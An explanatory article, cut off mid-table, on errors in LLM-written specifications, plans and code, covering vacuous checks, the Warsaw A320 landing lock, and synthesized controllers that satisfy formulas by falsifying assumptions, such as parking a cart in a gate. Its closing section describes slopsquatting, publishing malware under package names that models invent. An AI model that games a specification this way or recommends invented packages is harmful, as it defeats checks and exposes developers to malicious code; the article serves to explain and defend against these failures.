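# Hallucination in code, plans and formal specifications: how well-formed errors cause harm and how they are checked

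## How a wrong formula differs from a wrong sentence

Large language models are programs, trained on large collections of text, that produce new text in reply to an instruction. Much of that text is prose for people to read, but some is for machines: program code, plans for robots and software agents, and logical formulas that state how a system must behave. These are formal artifacts, which are texts that a machine acts on, written in a language with exact rules and meaning.

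A compiler or interpreter turns a program into operations that a computer carries out. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting state to a goal, and a robot or software agent executes it. Before that, a program called a validator often runs the plan on a formal model and reports whether the model permits every step and whether the plan reaches the goal. The standard language for such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which an engineer describes the starting state, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must and must not do. A model checker searches all reachable states of a system model for a violation of a specified property, and a synthesis tool automatically constructs a program, plan or controller from a specification.

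Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present as given something that neither the input nor the world supports. In prose, this is typically a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In a formal artifact, a hallucination might be a call to a function that no library contains, or a formula for a requirement that nobody stated. Such an artifact can still be well-formed, meaning that it obeys the grammar and typing rules of its language, so tools accept it. Being well-formed does not make it faithful, which requires that it express exactly what the person who gave the instruction intended.

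### A valve, a pump and three wrong formulas

Suppose an engineer gives the instruction "keep the valve closed whenever the pump runs". A specification would normally express this in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" for behaviour over time. One widely used version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, called a trace. In each state every basic statement, such as "the pump is running", is either true or false. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, give the operators in plain words:

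- always(x): x holds in every state from now on
- eventually(x): x holds in at least one state
- next(x): x holds in the next state
- x until y: y eventually holds, and x holds until that point

A formula with none of these operators applies only to the first state. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the idea to measured quantities and clock time, so a formula can require, for example, that pressure stay below five bar for the first ten seconds.

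The correct formula for the engineer's instruction is always(pump implies closed). An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the formula fails on exactly those traces in which the pump runs with the valve open at some moment. When the pump is off, the valve can be open or closed.

Three other formulas use the same two names and look much the same. The converse, always(closed implies pump), swaps the sides of the implication. The second, pump implies closed, leaves out "always". The third, always(pump and closed), replaces the implication with "and". The table shows the values of all four formulas on three short traces. Each state lists the pump first and the valve second, and the last state repeats forever.

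| Trace | always(pump implies closed) | always(closed implies pump) | pump implies closed | always(pump and closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off/open, on/open, off/open | false | true | true | false |
| off/closed, on/closed, off/closed | true | false | true | false |
| off/open, on/closed, off/open | true | true | true | false |

The top trace contains the fault the engineer wanted to rule out, and two of the wrong formulas accept it. The middle trace is harmless, but the converse rejects it because the valve is closed while the pump is off. The bottom trace shows ordinary operation, and only always(pump and closed) wrongly rejects it. An engineer who tested the formulas only on ordinary runs could not tell the correct one from the converse or from the version without "always".

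The errors also differ in whether they make the requirement too weak or too strong. Leaving out "always" makes it too weak. Every trace that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the shorter one, so a tool that uses the shorter one never raises a false alarm but misses every fault after the first state. Always(pump and closed) is too strong. It rules out the fault, but it also never lets the pump stop. The converse is too weak in one respect and too strong in another, because it allows the fault and forbids something harmless.

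People make these kinds of errors too. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. In the later rounds, the students got 47% of their answers wrong, and the researchers, who all had some prior exposure to LTL, got 28% wrong. The most common error was a missing "always". Their catalogue of errors also includes writing "both x and y hold" instead of "if x then y", which is the mistake in the third wrong formula above.

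Language models have trouble with implication as well. For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. The models often got the direction of the implication wrong, and only 17% of attempts were correct. A typical formula required that the override be permitted whenever neither condition held. When one of the conditions holds, the left side of that implication is false, so the whole implication is true and the formula doesn't restrict the override in the cases the requirement was meant to exclude.

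### Four tests

A formal artifact can fail at four successive points.

1. **It parses.** "always(pump implies" fails, for want of an ending.
2. **Its names and types resolve.** A formula about "valve_shut" fails if the system model declares no such signal, and so does one that compares a true-or-false signal with the number 5. An artifact that passes this test and the one before it is well-formed.
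3. **It can be executed or satisfied.** A program runs, a plan reaches its goal on the model, a formula is true on at least one trace. The formula "always(pump) and eventually(not pump)" is well-formed but contradicts itself.
4. **It is faithful.**

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) sort hallucinated code in nearly the same way, by the earliest stage of the toolchain that would catch the problem. They gave 270 impossible requests, such as a request to use a nonexistent library, to 17 models whose weights are publicly available. Of the hallucinated responses, 43% contained code that would compile and run, and the only error was a false claim about the code in a comment, a name or the accompanying prose.

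A machine can decide the first test without other information. For the second, it needs a list of what exists, such as a library's index or the signals in the system model, so that it can look up each name. Finding a name on the list does not prove that it is the right one, and attackers can exploit this by registering package names that models invent. A machine can also decide the third test for an LTL formula, or for a given plan on a given finite model. It can do so only partly for programs, because no algorithm can decide for every program and every input whether the program will finish. In practice, people run the program on some chosen inputs.

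Faithfulness is different because it can't be judged from the formula alone. The converse formula, always(closed implies pump), would be exactly right for an engineer who had asked "close the valve only while the pump runs", but it is unfaithful to other instructions. Checking it therefore requires the instruction, and sometimes also what the person meant by it. A machine can compare the formula with a reference formula or run a program against tests, but somebody has to write the reference or the tests, which raises the same question of whether those are faithful.

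Current models have difficulty mostly at this last point. Among their 450 formulas, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 2 syntax errors, 18 missing temporal operators, 32 omissions of something in the requirement, and 23 cases in which the formula could be true while the requirement was violated (one formula could contain several errors). Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, had earlier tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model picked out 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas needed, but assembled only 49 formulas correctly. Ma and colleagues call the rest "silent failures", because the syntax is valid and nothing signals that the meaning is wrong. GPT 5.2, the best single-attempt performer in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, was right 83% of the time. The two sets of requirements differ too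 much for these results to measure progress, and the studies found different weaknesses. GPT-4o had trouble combining the basic statements, whereas Newcomb and Ochoa judged that the formulas were often better than the wording of the basic statements in them, and counted 29 errors in how the models had formulated those statements.

*The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a request to find a day when three people can meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. A language model wrote this as constraints for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical formulas true. The constraints required each person to be free on at least one of their two days, but did not rule out the other days. A solver may then return Thursday as a day when all three are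 free. The code runs and the answer satisfies every constraint, but David and Emma cannot come. The paper's corrected version adds the missing exclusions, leaving only Tuesday.

### Passing for a trivial reason

Even a faithful formula can pass a check without the check having established much. Take these two lines:

```
Specification:  always(pump implies closed)
System:         the pump never starts
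```

The system satisfies the specification whatever the valve does. Such a result is vacuous, meaning that the system satisfies the formula for a trivial reason, such as a condition that never occurs. Under a more exact definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits to Beer and colleagues, a result is vacuous if one could replace some part of the formula with any other formula without changing the result. That is the case here. For example, the system still passes if "closed" is replaced with "open".

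The usual textbook case of vacuity is the requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which is true of any system that never produces a request. Similarly, the converse in the table above is true on the faulty trace only because the valve never closes there, so the condition "closed" is never met.

The formula in the two-line example is correct, but the model of the system may be wrong. For instance, its starting state may make it impossible for the pump to run. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives modelling errors as the main reason to stay suspicious after a successful check. Tools can automatically find many vacuous results in temporal logic. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that developers put on the work of AI agents, where the same problem recurs unnoticed. An example would be a test suite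 that reports no failures because it ran no tests.

### Mistake or hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether a hallucination differs from an ordinary mistake. Dasu and colleagues hold that it does, and their test is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. A quicksort routine with a wrong boundary is a mistake, because the algorithm is real and changing one condition fixes it. Code that imports a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because debugging can't fix it without removing the import itself. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, comparing a syntax error to a grammatical error, which breaks the language's own rules, whereas an invented library contradicts facts about the world.

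By contrast, *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) counts any code that fails to solve the given problem as hallucinated, whatever the cause. It does so for practical reasons. Users care about the outcome, and about 78% of the incorrect code in the paper's data had logic errors, which tools that inspect code without running it do little to catch. Under this definition, the faulty quicksort is a hallucination too.

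Kalai and colleagues take a position in between. They treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error with no special cause. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, up to small corrections, a model's rate of generating errors is at least twice this classifier's error rate. The model must therefore make errors where the training data offer no pattern for telling true from false, as with birthdays. Hallucinations could still be a distinct kind of error, but this account weakens the case that a separate mechanism produces them.

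Mistakes and hallucinations are also hard to tell apart in practice. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) classify typing "pritn" for "print" as a mistake and calling a function that the library lacks as a hallucination. Yet their list of hallucinations includes writing a bubble sort when the user asked for a merge sort, even though both algorithms exist. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that hallucination overlaps with the ordinary categories of bugs, and that few of the studies it covers identify hallucination as the cause of the bugs they report.

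The converse valve formula is on the boundary between a mistake and a hallucination. A perfect debugger would only have to swap two names, both of which exist, so by that test it is a mistake. But if the model adds the comment "this keeps the valve closed whenever the pump runs", the comment is false, and Dasu and colleagues would count the response as a hallucination even though the formula is the same.

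*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the disagreement. Under its definition, an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated reference world, which may be a document, a database or the state of a web page. A poor plan based on correct beliefs is therefore a planning error, not a hallucination. If the reference world for the valve formula is the list of signals in the plant, the converse contains no false claim. If the reference world is the engineer's instruction, and the converse counts as a claim about what the engineer asked for, that claim is false. Liu and colleagues concede that whoever designs the evaluation decides which claims an output contains.

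The second reading seems better for specifications. A program with a bug fails to do what somebody wants, but a specification reports what somebody wants, so a wrong one attributes to the engineer a requirement that the engineer never gave. That fits the definition of hallucination above and is close to the word's early use for summaries that contradict their source. The narrower distinction still matters for choosing a check, because a lookup that catches every invented name does not catch the converse.

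### What happens to a falsehood downstream

Someone usually reads a false sentence before it has any consequence, and that reader may doubt it, ask for a source, or notice that it conflicts with something else. Gao and colleagues point out that programming languages have to be unambiguous enough for a machine to parse and execute. The machine then runs the code without this scrutiny. Some of the responses that Dasu and colleagues collected included a warning that the requested thing might not exist, followed by code that used it anyway. A person who reads the whole response sees the warning, but it has no effect if an automated system extracts the code and runs it. In that study, 66% of the hallucinations came with complete code and no caveat.

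Carrying out a wrong plan changes the world, sometimes permanently. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can recall liquid that a pump has pushed through an open valve. A validator protects against such errors only to the extent that its model is correct. If the PDDL description omits the condition that the valve must be closed before the pump starts, the validator will approve a plan that starts the pump with the valve open.

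Every tool that takes a specification as input treats it as the standard of correctness. A model checker given "pump implies closed" would pass a system that behaves like the faulty trace in the table. A monitor checking the running plant against the converse would raise an alarm whenever the valve was closed with the pump off, but not during the actual fault. A synthesis tool given always(pump and closed) would, if it succeeded, build a controller that never switches the pump off. Greenman and colleagues observe that no safeguard catches a property its author has misunderstood, because the tool applies it regardless.

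The damage can also spread through design documents. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) studies diagrams that describe a program's parts and how they relate. An invented part or unsupported relation can look plausible enough to pass a quick inspection, then affect later design decisions and the code that developers generate from the diagram.

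## Controllers built from a wrong specification

Machines were built to wrong specifications long before language models began writing them. A well-documented example is Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 and hit an earth embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

### The landing at Warsaw

An airliner slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, with thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards, and with spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Full spoilers or reverse thrust in flight can be fatal, so the A320's software kept both locked until the aircraft had landed. No sensor measures "has landed", however, and the designers had to define it through things that sensors do measure. The Polish Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's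 *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives their definition, which amounts to this:

```
Spoilers may extend if:   both struts are compressed,
                          or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots
Reversers may deploy if:  both struts are compressed
```

A strut is the shock absorber in one leg of the main landing gear, and compressing it takes a load of at least 6,300 kg.

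The crew had heard warnings of windshear, meaning abrupt changes in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. At touchdown they also had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight. The pilots believed both legs were down and tried to brake, but the left strut did not compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel-speed alternative did not release the spoilers any earlier. The commission thought the tyres were probably sliding on water from the start of the rollout, which would have stopped the wheels from spinning up.

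The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more to stop. The wheel brakes came on about four seconds after the left landing gear touched down, and the report gives inconsistent reasons for the delay. In its narrative, the brakes needed a wheel speed of 72 knots, but in its technical description they depend on a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

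The commission found the aircraft serviceable. The software correctly evaluated the condition it had been given, so a test of the code against the written condition would have passed. But the condition was too strong. It required more than being on the ground, so it was false for nine seconds while at least one side of the aircraft was on the ground. The crew could not override the lock, and the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

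The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, since they landed with too much tailwind and too much speed when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It added that design features limiting the use of the brakes had affected the crew's actions. The designers also had no obviously right condition to use instead. A lock that opened as soon as one strut was compressed would also open when an aircraft touched down on one wheel and bounced back into the air.

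### Synthesis as a game

Engineers wrote the A320's condition, and then programmers implemented it. In reactive synthesis, a tool does the programming, working from a temporal-logic formula.

The tool treats control as a game that never ends. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, such as a sensor reading or the failure of an action, and the controller replies with outputs. The controller wins if the infinite trace they produce together satisfies the formula. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every behaviour the assumptions permit. If it does, the tool outputs the strategy as a finite state machine. Otherwise it reports that no such controller exists.

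Assumptions about the environment are necessary because few tasks are possible if the environment may do anything. A robot cannot guarantee to deliver a parcel, for example, if somebody may stand in the doorway forever. Engineers therefore write specifications of the form "assumptions imply guarantees". Many use a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), in which both sides consist of starting conditions, safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good keeps happening). Synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas for GR(1) the time grows only with the square of the size of the game between the controller and its environment.

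An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so the controller can also satisfy it by making the left side false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### A controller that blocks the gate

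Suppose that a machine may run only while a gate in front of it is clear. Carts from the rest of the factory pass through the gate, and the controller also has a cart of its own. The engineer writes:

```
always eventually(clear)  implies  always eventually(run)
```

"Always eventually" means infinitely often, because at every point in time the event will still happen again. So the formula means "if the gate is clear infinitely often, the machine runs infinitely often". Without the assumption on the left, the task would be unrealizable, since another cart could stop in the gate and never leave.

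| What happens | Gate clear infinitely often | Machine runs infinitely often | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other carts come and go, and the machine runs when the gate is clear | yes | yes | true |
| Other carts come and go, and the machine stands idle | yes | no | false |
| The controller parks its own cart in the gate for good | no | no | true |

Two strategies therefore satisfy the formula. A controller can wait for the gate to clear, run the machine, and wait again, or it can park its cart in the gate at the first opportunity and do nothing more. Parking makes the left side of the implication false, so the formula is true even though no work gets done. Nothing in the formula favors the useful strategy, so the tool may produce either one, and parking is if anything simpler.

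This result is vacuous, like the one for the pump that never starts. The pump's condition never occurred because of how somebody had modelled the system, whereas here the controller itself prevents the condition from occurring.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. In their example, a robot shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle and must visit two opposite corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the obstacle, which is really a second robot, will visit the other two corners infinitely often, and so will keep clearing the narrow passage between them. A sensible strategy is to take turns in the passage. But slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, produced a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle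 has left its corner, drives into that corner, and stays there for ever. The obstacle can then never return, which makes the assumption false and the specification true.

### Ways to close the loophole

An engineer who foresees the trick can forbid it by requiring that the controller's cart be out of the gate infinitely often. This requirement has to stand outside the implication. On the right side, with the other guarantees, it would have no effect, because parking the cart makes the left side false, and the implication then holds even if the guarantees fail.

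GR(1) tools treat safety guarantees more strictly than the plain implication does. The controller must keep them for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, even if a liveness assumption fails later. The controller would therefore have to obey a rule that the cart never stays in the gate for more than ten steps. Bloem and colleagues show the limits of this stricter reading with a controller that must grant requests. It can no longer win by withholding grants if it has to grant each request in the next step, but it still can if it only has to grant each request eventually.

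All of these repairs require someone to think of the parked cart, so researchers have looked for methods that do not. One is to reject bad assumptions in advance. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system cannot trivially falsify an assumption. Conner and colleagues use a test that applies this requirement with an ordinary synthesis tool. The test keeps the assumptions, drops the controller's safety rules, and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false". No controller can satisfy "false", so if the tool still finds a winning strategy, it must work by breaking an assumption. On the gate example, the test would find the parking trick. It can also raise a false alarm when the dropped safety rules would have prevented the trick, and Conner and colleagues use it only for diagnosis.

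Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis algorithm instead. They require a controller to be non-conflicting: at every point in every play, the environment must still be able to fulfil its liveness assumptions. The parked cart fails this requirement, and the patient controller passes. In the maze, their algorithm produced the strategy of taking turns. The requirement does not raise the asymptotic complexity of GR(1) synthesis. But it cannot be written into the LTL specification, because it concerns what could still happen from each state, and an LTL formula describes only what happens along one trace. Even a perfect translation of the engineer's words into LTL would therefore not express it, so the engineer has to choose a tool that enforces it.

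A third possibility is to inspect the finished controller. Conner and colleagues built an auditor for robot controllers that searches for deadlocks and for cycles from which the robot can never reach its goal. They tested several ways of specifying what a robot should do after an action fails, in six comparisons drawn from a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. Some specifications were realizable but still gave controllers that entered such a cycle. Only one formulation gave usable controllers in all six comparisons. The auditor blocks a defective controller before it reaches the robot, but it also relies on people to state the goal correctly. All the specifications, including the defective ones, came from hand-written rules and templates rather than a language model.

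### Assumptions that the world does not keep

A controller can also fail because an assumption about its environment was never true. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) is a case study of a small robot forklift with a sensor for obstacles ahead. The engineers assumed that whenever the robot was turning, the sensor would read "clear" in the next step. They inspected the synthesized controller and were satisfied with it. When they ran it, the forklift turned and stopped in a corner of the room, where a quarter turn leaves a robot facing another wall. A weaker assumption, that turning eventually leads to a clear reading, would have handled the corner, but it was still too strong. The engineers found a realistic version too complicated to formulate in GR(1).

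Once an assumption fails, the implication no longer constrains the controller. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must serve arriving planes, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If too many arrive, a controller that stops serving all of them still satisfies the specification. They want controllers to do as well as they can in such cases, and found that every approach available in 2014 failed to meet at least one of their goals. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after an assumption about the world has failed.

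The Warsaw lock can be described in the same way. Its designers in effect assumed that a landed aircraft would quickly compress both struts or spin up both sets of wheels. That is usually true, but it was false for an aircraft that landed fast and banked on a wet runway.

A guarantee that is too strong makes the whole specification too strong, so the controller does more than anyone asked, but an assumption that is too strong makes the specification too weak, because the controller has to meet the guarantees in fewer situations. If a language model adds a plausible assumption the engineer never made, such as that the gate clears regularly, it removes part of the requirement. The added assumption also makes synthesis more likely to succeed, so a successful run is no reason to trust it.

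### Language models that write the input

Several research systems let a user describe a control task in ordinary language, and a language model then writes the input to controller synthesis. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) worked on reach-avoid problems, in which a vehicle must reach a target without touching any obstacle. They wrote 20 problems and three paraphrases of each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each instruction and wrote a few lines of code giving the boundaries, obstacles and target. A conventional tool, Dionysos, then computed a controller that provably solves the problem described in that code.

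A second copy of GPT-4o checked the generated code against the original instruction. It returned either "True" or a list of mismatches, which went back to the first model for another attempt. After two failed attempts, the system stopped and showed the mismatches to the user instead of running the code.

| | GPT-4o solves the problem itself | GPT-4o writes the tool's input | The same, with checker |
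|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in at least one wording, of 20 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Problems solved in all three wordings, of 20 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Instructions handled correctly, of 60 | 7 | 34 | 39 |

The study's headline result, in the top row of the table, is a rise from 20% to 80% of problems solved. Most of that rise came from giving the computation to Dionysos. The checker added the last ten percentage points, but its more important contribution was to stop most of the wrong code from running, although a few cases got past it. The 80% figure is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any one wording worked, and a user normally gives an instruction once. Counting each wording separately gives 39 of 60, or 65%.

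The checker compares one text with another. It does not examine the vehicle's path or surroundings, so an instruction with the wrong coordinates for a wall would pass. Since both roles use the same model, a phrase that misleads the code writer may also mislead the checker. More rounds of checking did not help. Bayat and colleagues set the limit at two because in longer exchanges the code writer sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass. None of the generated code contained a syntax error. All the failures were errors of meaning, such as an obstacle in the wrong position, and Dionysos would then compute a provably correct route around the misplaced obstacle.

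The same group later replaced the code with temporal logic. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 4,736 instructions for a vehicle that moves among coloured regions. When they built a controller from a single translation, synthesis succeeded for 88.5% of the instructions. For 34.5% of all instructions, the system issued a controller whose formula was not equivalent to the intended one, and for 22.7% the formula did not even imply the intended one. By the second measure, about a quarter of the controllers issued came with no assurance that they would do what the user meant, though some may have done so anyway, because a controller can satisfy a requirement that its formula does not contain.

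The more lenient measure accepts formulas that are too strong, because a controller that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies the intended one. This is reasonable for safety, but the measure would also accept always(pump and closed), under which the pump can never stop. A method that combines several translations and puts a statistical bound on the remaining risk reduced the 22.7% to 13.5%, but it issued no controllers when the bound was set at 10%.

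Two details of NL2RCtrl's design address the dangers described above. The system instructs the model not to introduce assumptions about the domain that the user has not stated. It also adds "never enter an obstacle" to every formula itself instead of leaving obstacle avoidance to the model, so a mistranslation can send the vehicle to the wrong region but cannot remove that rule.

The synthesis step has meanwhile become much easier. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave specifications from the annual synthesis competition to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The models wrote hardware designs in Verilog, and a model checker tested each design against the specification. If it found a trace that violated the specification, the model received that trace and had up to two attempts to repair the design. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 problems, compared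 with 1,297 for the winner of the 2025 competition. A design that passes the model checker can be trusted however it was produced, provided that the specification is right.

*Natural Synthesis* then described 57 difficult designs in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each description into a formal specification and built a design from it. On average over three runs, 33.7 designs satisfied the model's own specification, but only 25.7 also satisfied the correct one, which had been held back. So about 8 of the 33.7 designs that passed the model's specification, or nearly a quarter, did not also pass the correct one. *Natural Synthesis* concludes from these numbers that a shift in meaning is not a dominant issue. That is fair for a research prototype, but someone with only the model's specification could not have told which designs made up that quarter.

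Comparing the specifications directly was less conclusive. A tool proved 9.3 of them equivalent to the correct one and 8.7 different, and ran out of time on 26.3. The remaining 12.7 never became syntactically valid. Attempts to fix the syntax sometimes damaged the meaning, because the model's edits were then aimed at getting the specification accepted. When the model skipped the formal specification and wrote Verilog directly from the English text, slightly more designs were correct (31.7 versus 30.0). The advantage of a specification is that an engineer can read and correct it.

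*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a language model both to translate the user's constraints into logic and to write the plan that has to satisfy them. A verifier checks the plan against the translated constraints and explains any violation, and the model tries again. Xu and colleagues describe this as end-to-end assurance. The verifier catches plans that break the formulas, but it cannot detect a mistranslated constraint. In that case, retrying can make the plan worse, because the loop will reject a plan that follows the user's words until the model produces one that follows the wrong formula.

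### What safety standards ask for

Safety engineering has long separated validating requirements, which checks whether they are the right ones, from verifying code, which checks whether it meets them. In civil aviation, the guideline ARP4754B covers the validation of requirements for aircraft systems. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, starts from the validated requirements and calls for evidence from reviews, analyses and tests that the software meets each one. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, engineers derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis before anyone writes software. In that standard, "validation" instead means a final check of the finished system against those requirements.

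Both standards also regulate tools. Under DO-178C, a team must qualify any tool that automates or replaces a required step if nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 sets five levels of qualification, with the strictest for tools that could insert an error into the airborne software and the least strict for tools that could only miss one. IEC 61508 similarly distinguishes between text editors, testing tools and compilers. A team may use an unqualified tool but must verify its output as if a person had written it.

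On this reading, a language model could draft code for an aircraft, as long as people then did all the verification the standard requires. A model whose approval replaced a review would itself need qualification, so the team would have to state what the tool does and demonstrate that it does so reliably. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that today for a general-purpose model whose answers vary from run to run.

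In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety who also analysed the Warsaw accident, takes a stricter position. Ladkin was answering a claim on a mailing list that language models would inevitably replace conventional code in critical systems. Ladkin's quick answer to whether code developed by a language model can satisfy DO-178C, IEC 61508 or the car industry's ISO 26262 is "no". IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for code, and a model might hallucinate that it had met them all. Ladkin reported in July 2025 that experts were drafting ISO/IEC 22440, a new document on how to use neural networks enclosed within critical systems, but that work concerns networks that run as part of the product, not models that write its code. Ladkin's answer is one expert's judgement, but it is consistent with the tool rules, because both leave the burden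 of proof with people.

These rules offer less protection when a model writes the requirements, because validating a requirement depends largely on experts reading it and noticing errors. If they approve a formula like the one for the gate, developers can follow the standard at every later step and still build a controller that parks its cart.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would base the safety of AI systems in general on formal specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.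 The proof may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. The approach is appealing because nobody would need to understand the inside of a neural network to trust its output, just as nobody needs to know how GPT-5.5 found a circuit that a model checker has approved.

The main objection is that a proof is only as reliable as the world model and the specification it depends on. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbolic models and not to the physical world, and that we don't have models detailed enough to rule out serious harms or the measurements such models would need. The cases above support this on a small scale. A proof about the Lego forklift would have relied on a false statement about corners. The gate's specification would permit a machine that never runs, even if the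 world model were perfect and the proof valid.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a safety specification does not have to capture everything people want. A list of outcomes to exclude is easier to write than a full description of useful work, and a parked cart harms nobody. They can also reply that a world model can be made deliberately cautious by allowing for more behaviours than will really occur. Both replies are strongest for narrow systems, such as a vehicle with a fixed map of obstacles, and weaker where inaction is dangerous. The A320's lock was a cautious rule to stop braking devices from deploying in the air, which is a real hazard, but it contributed to an accident by keeping them off on the ground.

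### Whether such an error has caused an accident

Investigators do not appear to have traced any publicly known accident to a specification written by a language model. The wrong formulas in the studies above appeared in benchmarks and simulations, where the researchers had the correct answers to compare them with.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, partly because few such systems are in service and partly because investigators may not record this kind of cause. The Warsaw report describes the braking logic in detail, but its statement of causes begins with the crew and mentions the logic only as something that affected their actions. The report lists the embankment that the aircraft hit among its findings but not among the causes. *warsaw a320*, a web page that collects material about the accident, notes that a later formal analysis by Michael Höhl and Ladkin brought out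 fundamental causal factors that the report mentions but does not list as causes. If a model had written the landing condition, the flight recorders would still have shown a system that worked as specified and a crew that landed too fast.

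## Package names that do not exist

A package name is easier to check than a formula for a landing lock or a factory gate. A public registry lists every package that exists, but no tool can look up whether a formula is the right one. Language models still invent package names, and because the registries are open, anyone can publish a package under an invented name.

### From a name to running code

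A package is a bundle of code that a programmer publishes for others to use. The main registry for Python packages is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. The command `pip install`, followed by a name, fetches whatever PyPI holds under exactly that name, and that code can then run with the user's permissions. If nobody has published a package under an invented name, the command fails and the developer loses a few minutes.

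Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how an attacker can exploit nonexistent package names. The attacker asks a model programming questions, notes which nonexistent packages appear in the answers, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. When a developer later asks something similar and the model gives the same name, the install command succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. The attacker does not have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Publishing on either registry is free and requires only an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

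Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026). The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older attack that publishes malware under a misspelling of a popular package's name. Slopsquatting doesn't depend on typing mistakes, because a model can give many people the same wrong name.

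### How often models invent package names

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one of the models.

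In April 2026, Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models and obtained 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the earlier ones. It gives these rates, in percent:

| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
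| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
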